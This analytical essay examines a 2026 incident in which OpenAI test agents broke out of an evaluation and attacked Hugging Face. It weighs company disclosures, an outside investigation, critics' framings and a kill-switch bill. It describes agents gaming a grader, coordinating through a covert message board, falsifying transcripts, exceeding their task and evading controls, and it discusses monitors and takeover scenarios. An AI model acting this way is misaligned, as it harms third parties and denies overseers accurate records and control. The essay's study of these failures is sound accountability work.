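Hugging Face was the first to go public, with its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, and Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company did not know which model was responsible, but suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model without safeguards. Both suggestions pointed to an outside attacker, so for five days the public had little reason to suspect an accident at an AI company.

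The disclosure also included advice that suited Hugging Face's business, which depends on open models. Commercial models had refused to analyse the records of the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open model instead and advised other defenders to have one ready. The advice did respond to a real difficulty, and the company added that it was not arguing against safeguards.

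### OpenAI's first account, 21 July

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again, about Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI staff had found while investigating the alert on their own network. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the break-in, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.

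The next day OpenAI published a post titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The two companies were working together, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, supplied a friendly quotation. But the word "partner" put OpenAI on the same footing as the company its models had broken into, and the title did not disclose whose models were to blame. By 25 July Delangue was publicly asking OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

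In the post, OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and "an even more capable pre-release model". It called the incident "unprecedented" and said it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". The models had escaped from a "highly isolated environment", and all the evidence suggested that they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". OpenAI labelled these findings preliminary.

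The capability was real, since the agents had found new flaws and used them against a working company. But OpenAI's post exaggerated it by leaving out much of what had made the escape possible. Readers learned that models had defeated strong isolation, but not that agents had been getting out through the same internal service since May, or that OpenAI had restarted the tests the day before they got out that way again. Escaping a badly monitored environment takes less skill than escaping a well-monitored one, so leaving out OpenAI's failures made its models look more capable, as well as making the company look more careful.

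The post's omissions also deflated the threat, because they made a repeated failure of control look like a single surprise. The post did not mention the administrator-level compromise that OpenAI's staff had investigated on 5 July, or the message board that agents had been running in 311 storage areas, which staff had shut down in the early hours of 20 July. It did disclose that the models had moved through OpenAI's research systems on their way to the internet. OpenAI could not yet have known everything, such as how many agents had taken part.

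The post gave no dates either. It said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity "internally". That was true of the alert on 19 July, but that alert concerned OpenAI's own network and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The post credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion into its systems.

The word "hyperfocused" was reassuring because it implied that the models had no wider aims. OpenAI used it one day after linking its agents to the break-in, when nobody could have read more than a fraction of the records. Applying such a low standard to reassuring evidence is the reverse of Kaufmann's third mark of threat inflation.

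### The updates of 28 and 29 July

On 24 July, OpenAI promised a technical report after other AI executives demanded more details, as reported in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI added a list of new facts to its original post.

The "pre-release" model turned out to be a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI also said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. This was true, but the technical report later disclosed that another unreleased model had regained administrator access to the internal service on 19 July. The report also disclosed that this model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product, though OpenAI described it as a distinct model with different later training.

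The update also disclosed other victims. The agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI said the agents had used one of the four as a relay and another for storage, and had only read data in the other two. In August, it gave a more serious description of what seems to have been the relay. An agent had taken control of a customer's program on Modal, a cloud computing company, and agents had used it as a base for the attack. Modal's own platform was unharmed.

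OpenAI also said that it had found no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Its staff already knew that agents had gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July. The statement is hard to defend unless OpenAI was referring only to harm to other companies.

On 29 July OpenAI named its outside reviewers. The security firm CrowdStrike was checking the technical findings, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were studying how the models had behaved. According to the technical report, CrowdStrike's role was to assist OpenAI's lawyers, so its involvement is weaker evidence than a published review by a firm without that role.

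The blogger Philipp Dubach defends these updates in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. He argues that dated corrections preserve what a company knew and when, and that the real failure would have been to change the claims silently. This is a fair defence of adding the new facts about the prototype and the four accounts, but it does not cover the warnings from May and June, which OpenAI's staff had known about before the first post and which the updates still left out.

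### The Black Hat talk, 5 August

Two OpenAI employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, gave the first detailed account at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. They said the agents had coordinated their attacks through an improvised message board and had compromised OpenAI's own systems before attacking Hugging Face (SC Media, 2026). OpenAI had believed in early July that it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

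The talk changed the story from one escape to a series. But the speakers also called the episode a "watershed moment" for cybersecurity and warned organisations to invest in autonomous defences, according to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026). This lesson suited OpenAI better than one about supervising its own tests, because the company had invited defenders to apply for access to its models in its first post.

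Five days later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that OpenAI's staff "didn't notice for weeks" what the agents were doing. In its next account, OpenAI revealed that some staff had noticed, which was in one respect worse than not noticing.

### OpenAI's reports of 26 August

OpenAI published the technical report together with a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both disclosed that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The report also disclosed an alert on 27 June. Staff who responded to it understood that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route through the network, but still advised that the test could continue. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

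The report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have". The post admits more fault, but it leaves out the alert of 27 June, which the report includes and which is the clearest case of a missed chance to stop. Even the report calls the test environment "secure" in a heading, a few pages before it explains how agents got out.

OpenAI also traced the behaviour to its own training. Some training tasks had rewarded agents for breaking into off-limits parts of their environment, which encouraged them to do it again. Such attempts became more common during one of the training runs that produced the prototype, as did the more serious forms of unauthorised communication. The test then made the problem worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board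 were among them. OpenAI still called the incident an "outlier scenario", which fits poorly with its finding that the behaviour behind it had become more common during training.

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It said that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weak evidence of how well they would catch a new kind of failure, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make them better at spotting this behaviour.

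In the blog post, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that today's models make "loss-of-control incidents" possible. In July it had described models with a narrow goal. Now it said the incident "should never have occurred" and that its largest planned training run of this kind was on hold. These are statements against interest, which are more credible because they hurt the speaker if people believe them. In the same post, OpenAI also advertised its models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative" and said that many other companies' models would soon be as capable, which made its failure look like the whole industry's problem.

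The phrase "loss of control" is justified if it means that OpenAI failed to keep its agents within their limits and did not find out in time. It is an exaggeration if readers take it to mean that the agents were trying to free themselves from people. Most of what is known about the agents' aims comes from METR and Redwood.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no fee, but the three used free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis. OpenAI set the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had asked for the one on whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour.

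Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, relied on more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI at first supplied only about 285 transcripts. When the investigators tried to trace messages to their writers, they realised that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI checked and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then supplied a much fuller set, and the investigators could match 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced each one.

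| Question | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents used the main message board? | About 1,200 | Text search of transcripts |
| How many joined the attack on Hugging Face? | About 700 | AI classification of all transcripts |
| Did they recognise that it was out of bounds? | Often | AI classification of 10–30 transcripts |
| Did any of them alert a person? | No, though 3 to 6 considered it | AI classification of all transcripts |
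| How many falsified part of their own record? | At least 96, or about 7 percent | AI classification, which missed some cases |

The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly in the hope of learning how the grader for their test worked, a stranger aim than OpenAI had first reported. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a program by using one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible. Within hours, agents had found another way to produce the flags, but a public paper about the test led them to expect that the grader would reject flags obtained that way. They spent days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted them at the start and passed.

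Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified about 60 percent as mainly trying to understand the grader and about 30 percent as mainly looking for solutions or records of other attempts. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, OpenAI's July statement that the models had gone to Hugging Face for test solutions was true of only a minority of these agents.

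"Hyperfocused" also doesn't describe the agents that gave up on their own tasks to help others. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, after other agents urged them to help the group. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others set up mailboxes, reserved shared resources and asked for objections before a risky step. The system often worked badly. One agent waited about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead, and others complained that someone had overwritten their work.

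Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One justified the attack by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to join because it judged the activity malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Of the 533 agents already using the board some hours before the attack, more than 90 percent soon joined in.

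Of the findings, the falsified records have the most serious implications for later investigations. Agents developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to deceive the automated grader. Signs that agents meant to deceive people were rare and weak, although some gave harmless-sounding labels to malicious changes they made at Hugging Face.

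OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, seems to contradict this. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and thought that a grader checking for cheating would have used such records. The two sides may have meant different records, but the investigators could not resolve the difference because they had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

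The attack lost force early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues thought that something outside the agents' control had probably shut them down, but they did not know what. A deliberate response to the break-in is unlikely, since OpenAI says it did not detect the activity until 19 July. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

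### How independent the investigation was

The METR and Redwood report has the word "independent" in its title, and there are good reasons to object to it. OpenAI chose dates that excluded the sightings in May and everything after 13 July, including the takeover of its own research cluster. The agreed questions excluded the subjects on which OpenAI had most to lose: the quality of its safeguards, its response to the warnings and its plans to prevent a repeat.

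OpenAI also had some control over the text. It could remove any nonpublic information, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the authors had to paraphrase the rest. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They secured the right to describe the terms of the work, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text.

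METR needs good relations with AI companies to get this kind of access. In a footnote, the authors acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The admission makes them more credible, but it also gives readers reason to suspect that the wording is milder than it would otherwise have been.

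The method of analysis was a further weakness. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. They could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. They also had no access to the prototype, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved.

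Two facts count against these objections. The investigators asked for more data and got it, and they published findings that conflict with OpenAI's own. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did between 8 and 13 July, but it provides almost none about why OpenAI failed to stop them, which was outside its scope. For that, the public has to rely on OpenAI, which published its reports while it was still reviewing how its staff had responded.

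The agreed scope also excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. On 4 September Reuters reported that two researchers, working without OpenAI's help, had found more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI agents on a German-language website for programmers. The agents had used the site as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks and get around restrictions. According to The Next Web's summary of the Reuters report, the activity dated from May, and OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks without making it public. They may therefore have known before 26 August, when OpenAI published what it called its full account of the Hugging Face incident.

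## The Hugging Face breach as told by critics, rivals, campaigners and legislators

OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but it didn't publish its technical report until 26 August. For those five weeks, outsiders explained the break-in without most of the evidence. Many also wanted something, such as a law, a ban, new customers or recognition that they had been right. The August reports make it possible to check the outsiders' claims.

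### The publicity-stunt theory

Many people at first thought OpenAI had staged or invented the incident. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, counted 81 uses of the word "marketing" in one discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Skeptics argued that OpenAI depended on investors and would soon sell shares to the public, and that a model able to hack a company by accident would impress investors. AI companies had also called their models dangerous before.

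The order of events counts heavily against the hoax theory. The software developer Martin Alderson, in *The first known runaway AI agent*, notes that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI did, without naming OpenAI. A hoax would have required Hugging Face to deceive its own users and the police for another company's benefit. Alderson adds that if the aim were to discredit open models, Hugging Face would hardly have said that it needed one to investigate.

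Hugging Face did not say which agencies it had told, which weakens the police report as evidence. Combs reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment on whether OpenAI had reported the matter. But by late August investigators from METR and Redwood Research had analysed the AI agents' own records and found nothing to suggest a hoax.

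In a milder version of the theory, the break-in was real but OpenAI used it as advertising. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, called OpenAI's post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Heather Ceylan, the security chief of the software company Box, noticed that both companies came out looking good, OpenAI by showing off a frightening capability while presenting itself as responsible, and Hugging Face by promoting open collaboration. This version has held up better, because OpenAI's first post left out the failures that had made the escape easier.

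### Ordinary negligence

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argued that the incident showed a careless company, not an uncontrollable machine. She wrote that OpenAI's apology "doubles as an advertisement", and she accused the industry of criti-hype, because warnings about an all-powerful model repeat its maker's boast. She also quoted two security specialists. Dan Guido, of the firm Trail of Bits, called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams, who teaches for the advisory firm IANS, suspected that OpenAI's controls had failed and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again.

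Guido and Williams work for firms that sell security advice, so they benefit when people believe that good controls prevent disasters, but the August report supported them. According to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Williams then said that OpenAI's security team had known its agents were exploiting an internal service and had failed to add enough monitoring, and called this "nothing short of negligence".

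Klonick ended with a stronger claim, that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". This conflicts with what she wrote in the same article, that they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. OpenAI's technical report gives further reasons to doubt her claim. Staff had blocked the routes they knew about after the crash in early July, and the agents then found a different flaw. OpenAI's network controls also blocked one agent before it found a way around them.

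Other facts in the same report fit the image well. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to the internal service, so they could leave each other messages there without exploiting any flaw. It had also restarted the tests in July despite the warnings its staff had seen in May and June. Alderson had already observed that companies use this kind of software to manage engineers' downloads, not to contain a hostile program, yet OpenAI was relying on it for containment after its agents had already broken through it. The agents also found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the public internet, so OpenAI was not the only one to leave something open.

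### Whether anything unexpected happened

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, criticised OpenAI as harshly as Klonick did but played down the event more, writing that "Nothing fundamentally surprising or scary happened". He argued that the test existed to make models hack, and that a language model only proposes steps, which a control program carries out. In his account, the model had proposed an odd plan and the program had followed it. He also cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were unsurprised when one happened.

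The August findings support Newport's point that an escape was foreseeable, but they contradict his account of it. He described one system carrying out one plan, whereas Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 cooperating agents. OpenAI's report describes the communication between agents as unexpected. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that she had been very wrong about five aspects of the incident, including its scale and the agents' goals.

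Newport also noted that models taking this test often succeed by exploiting a flaw other than the one they were given. Doing so departs much less from their instructions than attacking another company does.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in Fortune (2026) that specialists had long expected an incident like the Hugging Face breach and still did not know how to prevent one. She and Newport agree that it was foreseeable, but he concludes that most people have little to worry about and she concludes the opposite. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* separated the question of whether the breach was foreseeable from the question of how dangerous it was better than most early accounts. It called the escape "a classic containment failure" and said the new element was that an AI agent had carried out the whole attack unsupervised.

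### Branding that underplayed the harm

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute and has long criticised large AI companies, thought OpenAI had made the incident sound too mild. She called its announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing", as Combs reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had thanked Hugging Face for its "partnership", although Hugging Face had caught an intrusion that turned out to come from OpenAI. Gebru said she would have expected someone to go to prison, but instead the press was discussing rogue models.

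Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, made a similar point. He said that if a chemical company announced that an especially potent product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood, nobody would marvel at the chemistry.

Gebru's objection to the word "partnership" looks stronger now that the earlier warnings are public. Her description of the culprit as "someone using bots" does not fit the evidence, because nobody at OpenAI directed the agents at Hugging Face. The lack of human direction also matters for her remark about prison. Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the law on AI-enabled hacking is unclear because the offence depends on a person knowingly breaking in.

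Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the technical report came out, CyberScoop reported.

### A warning shot

Researchers who had warned for years that companies might lose control of their models saw the breach as confirmation. Some AI security experts had said that policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 American nuclear plant accident. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked whether the breach was that event.

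Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk from AI, said the breach demonstrated the threat of superintelligent AI. According to Klonick, he renewed his call for an international ban on developing it and compared the most advanced models to biological weapons. The breach shows that a leading company could not contain models it was testing, but it does not show how close anyone is to superintelligence or whether a ban would work better than security rules.

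Cotra had seen far more of the evidence. Writing in a personal capacity, she called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last clear one. She felt it was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She predicted that within six months agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, which some readers mistook for a prediction of a takeover in that time. She thought a takeover could plausibly follow if the hidden agents disabled the company's monitoring, people kept supplying them with computing power, and companies and governments came to depend on them.

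The "halfway" figure describes a feeling and is not based on any scale. The prediction about hidden operations can be tested, but its six-month window runs until February 2027. The later steps are much more speculative. Cotra presents them as a possibility, and readers who repeat the story without saying so inflate the threat.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in August, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that the company thought its problem was "mostly prosaic", meaning that ordinary engineering could fix it. Those who call the breach negligence and those who call it a warning disagree mainly about this. If poor security was the whole cause, better security will solve the problem, but if training also makes more capable models more likely to break out, security will have to keep improving just to remain as effective as it is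 now.

The August report contains evidence for both views. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded agents for breaking into off-limits systems, which supports Mowshowitz's view. It also found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that customers get. That supports the prosaic view, although OpenAI ran the experiment itself and called it preliminary. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and among that many, even a very low rate can produce some attacks.

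### The charge of denial

In his Platformer column *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Casey Newton accused sceptics of refusing to face what had happened. He discloses at the top that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and warns publicly about dangerous AI, so it stood to gain if readers accepted Newton's argument.

Newton answered three objections he had met on the social network Bluesky:

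- **The attack was a marketing stunt.** Newton replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models for days and that law enforcement was involved. He conceded that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of capability, but doubted that this outweighed the damage of having a model it could not control.
- **Software has no intentions, so there is nothing to worry about.** He answered that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them.
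- **The models are not sentient and were only imitating hacker stories.** He said that a company under attack has little reason to care where the attacker got the idea.

The August findings support all three answers, and none depends on trusting Newton. But he chose opponents who were easy to rebut. Klonick, Guido and Williams accepted that the break-in was real and serious, and disagreed about its cause. Calling scepticism "denialism" makes it easy to confuse them with people who thought OpenAI had made the story up.

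Newton also pointed to a commitment outsiders could check. OpenAI's safety framework says the company will halt development of a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, until it has specified suitable safeguards. He asked whether the new model met that description and got no answer. According to the technical report released later, OpenAI had stopped all training of the research prototype on 25 July.

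### "Rogue", "escaped", "misconfigured" and "cheating"

Each of the common words for the incident implies a different split of blame between the models and OpenAI, so the choice of word mattered here, despite Newton's complaint that sceptics are obsessed with definitions.

| Word | What it suggests about the models | What it suggests about OpenAI | How well it fits the August findings |
|---|---|---|---|
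| Rogue | They disobeyed, or had aims of their own | Its product turned on it | Many agents knew they were exceeding their task, but training had rewarded similar behaviour |
| Escaped | They were skilled and wanted to get out | It had built a secure prison | They got past real controls, but mainly to pass a test |
| Misconfigured | They did little that was remarkable | Someone chose a wrong setting | It leaves out the unknown flaws and the decisions to keep testing |
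| Cheating | They broke the rules of a test | It was a teacher whose pupils misbehaved | It fits the motive but leaves out the victim |

The word "rogue" caused the most argument. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media lab, told Straight Arrow that it lets a company say "it's not us to blame, it's the model". Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that switching off safeguards is a human decision and that the AI had followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told NPR that the attack was the most autonomous hacking operation by a language model yet seen.

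Cools was right about the safeguards but not about the instructions. The test did not require an attack on another company, and many agents had recognised this. They were rogue in the way a rogue trader is, acting without authority on the employer's premises. A bank is still responsible for supervising its traders, especially if it has rewarded them before for breaking the rules. "Rogue" is misleading when it implies a revolt against people. Newport took it that way when he reassured readers that "Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, was not about to become sentient.

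The models kept running on OpenAI's computers and reached other companies' systems from there, so "escaped" is misleading if it suggests that they moved elsewhere.

Calling a break-in at another company "cheating" makes it sound like a school prank. Shea-Blymyer compared the agents to a student who goes to the teacher's house to steal the answer key. The comparison was reasonable in July, but METR and Redwood later found that most of the agents they classified were trying to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI still wrote in its technical report, published the same day as those findings, that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online".

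### Open models and security products

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, saw the breach as an argument for open models. He said it "proves a point we've long believed", that no company working in secret can make AI safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). His co-founder Thomas Wolf argued that defenders need tools nearly as good as the attacker's within hours or even minutes.

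On 27 July the chipmaker Nvidia took up the argument and launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies and other organisations that promise to share open tools for defending software. It had more than 40 members at its launch, according to Platformer, and Nvidia later counted over 120. Its members include Hugging Face; CrowdStrike, which was helping OpenAI's lawyers with the investigation; and JFrog, whose software the agents had used to reach the internet.

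Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* called the breach "a clear reminder" that defenders need open models, and asked policymakers to treat such models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and avoid blanket restrictions. Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026) notes that Washington was then debating whether to restrict open models. Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose restrictions, since it can sell chips to anyone who wants to run an open model. Newton thought the alliance was mostly a lobbying effort. His tie to Anthropic matters more here than in his answers to the sceptics, because Anthropic had lobbied on the other side. However, Nvidia's appeal to policymakers supports his reading.

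The alliance based its case on a real problem. Commercial models had refused to help Hugging Face, and an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had analysed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. This shows that defenders need a capable model that won't refuse them, but not that the model has to be open, because a company can also give trusted defenders a less restricted version of a closed model. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access, but only after the attack. The incident also can't show what attackers would do with an open model as capable as OpenAI's prototype. Nvidia acknowledges that people can misuse open models, and says closed ones carry the same risk.

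Security vendors used the breach to promote their products. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI's agent escaped its sandbox during a security test* (2026) gave a measured account, noting that the intrusion was limited and did not involve human-like intent, and then invited readers to download the company's software. A program for home computers would not have protected Hugging Face's servers. WatchGuard's *OpenAI's Lab Rat Escapes* concluded that organisations need "AI-powered defense across the security stack". OpenAI's own failures suggest a narrower lesson, which is to watch the systems it already had and act on the alerts.

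The consultancy Luta Security described "a model doing exactly what it was told", through gaps that nobody knew about. The August report contradicts the claim that the model did what it was told. It also weakens the claim that nobody knew about the gaps, because although the last flaw was new, staff already knew that agents had broken into the same service.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to require AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. "Powerful AI systems can go rogue," Lieu said, as quoted in his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. The breach gave the sponsors an argument for a bill already in draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a drafting date of 13 July,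 three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

The bill covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. Such a company would have to keep the ability to stop a system, cut off its users or shut it down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The bill recognises four kinds:

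- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from those monitoring it
- a loss of control, such as a system pursuing a goal its developer did not intend

If the department decided that an incident had occurred, it could order the company to slow or stop the system. The company could appeal but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), describes a wider power to shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, the department could give such an order only after an incident.

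The bill might not have applied to the breach. It counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports, and this one began inside a test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but the bill does not specify this. The prototype behind most of the attack was not offered to anyone, so it would probably have fallen outside the bill's definition as well. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but it was new, and the revenue test, read literally, would exempt a model in its first calendar year unless the department counted it together with earlier versions.

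A shutdown switch would also have made little difference in July, because OpenAI could already stop its agents. It did so once it understood what they were doing, but it failed to notice in time.

Rep. Ted Lieu kept citing similar cases, saying in his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that closed models were "already" hacking other companies without permission. Anthropic and Meta had by then begun to disclose their own incidents, but these had also happened during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The bill's exclusion could therefore apply to them too.

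In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected caucus chair on 18 November, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. In terms of securitization theory, he had made a securitizing move, but the audience with the power to act had not yet accepted it.

### Which disagreements were about policy

By the end of August the main facts were no longer in serious dispute. The break-in was real, nobody had ordered it, the agents had shown considerable skill, and OpenAI had missed several chances to stop them. Klonick, who opposed a kill switch, and Miotti, who wanted a ban, could both accept these facts without changing their positions.

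Klonick objects to the switch because it treats an overly powerful machine as the problem. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their models, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to third parties. She also warns that a poor rule is hard to replace once companies have built their procedures around it, citing website cookie notices as an example. The bill does require reporting but largely leaves out testing, so her case against it is stronger on testing.

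Supporters of a ban doubt that audits would be enough if models keep improving faster than the means of controlling them. The breach cannot show whether they are right, because OpenAI was not applying the controls that Klonick recommends. An escape from a well-monitored, independently audited laboratory would be much stronger evidence for Miotti's position.

The two sides agree more about rules for models that companies use only internally. Klonick observes that most existing and proposed AI laws do not cover such models, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the prototype either. Lieu is now drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which could come closer to covering these models than the bill he introduced two days after OpenAI's admission.

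## How companies described their own failures: Cruise, Amazon, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach left out warnings that its own staff had seen. Other companies have also held most of the records after a failure and been the first to describe it. They can make an incident look smaller by leaving out the worst part, naming a cause other than their product, or blaming a contractor. Every sentence in such an account may be true, so readers have to compare the account with what the company knew at the time as well as check each sentence.

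### Cruise leaves out the dragging

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, then pulled forward, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise later said the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

Some early news reports wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision. Cruise corrected them, but the video it showed journalists ended just before its own car reached the pedestrian, so it left out what that car did to her.

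Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what the company had told officials. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. According to its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. What Cruise then disclosed depended on the audience:

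| Audience | What Cruise disclosed |
|---|---|
| Journalists | A video that ended before the Cruise car's impact, and nothing about the dragging |
| Federal road safety agency (NHTSA) | No spoken account of the dragging at first, but a copy of the full video within hours of the meeting |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed: the DMV says it saw only part of the video, and Cruise staff say they played all of it |
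| California Public Utilities Commission | Nothing about the dragging at first; Cruise staff say the commission declined an offer to see the full video |
| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | The full video and a full discussion of the dragging, according to Cruise staff |

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant to inform officials by playing the full video and letting the "video speak for itself". Staff expected officials to ask about the dragging once they saw it. But in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise described what they had missed. Some Cruise staff in those meetings had not known about the dragging until they watched the video with the officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

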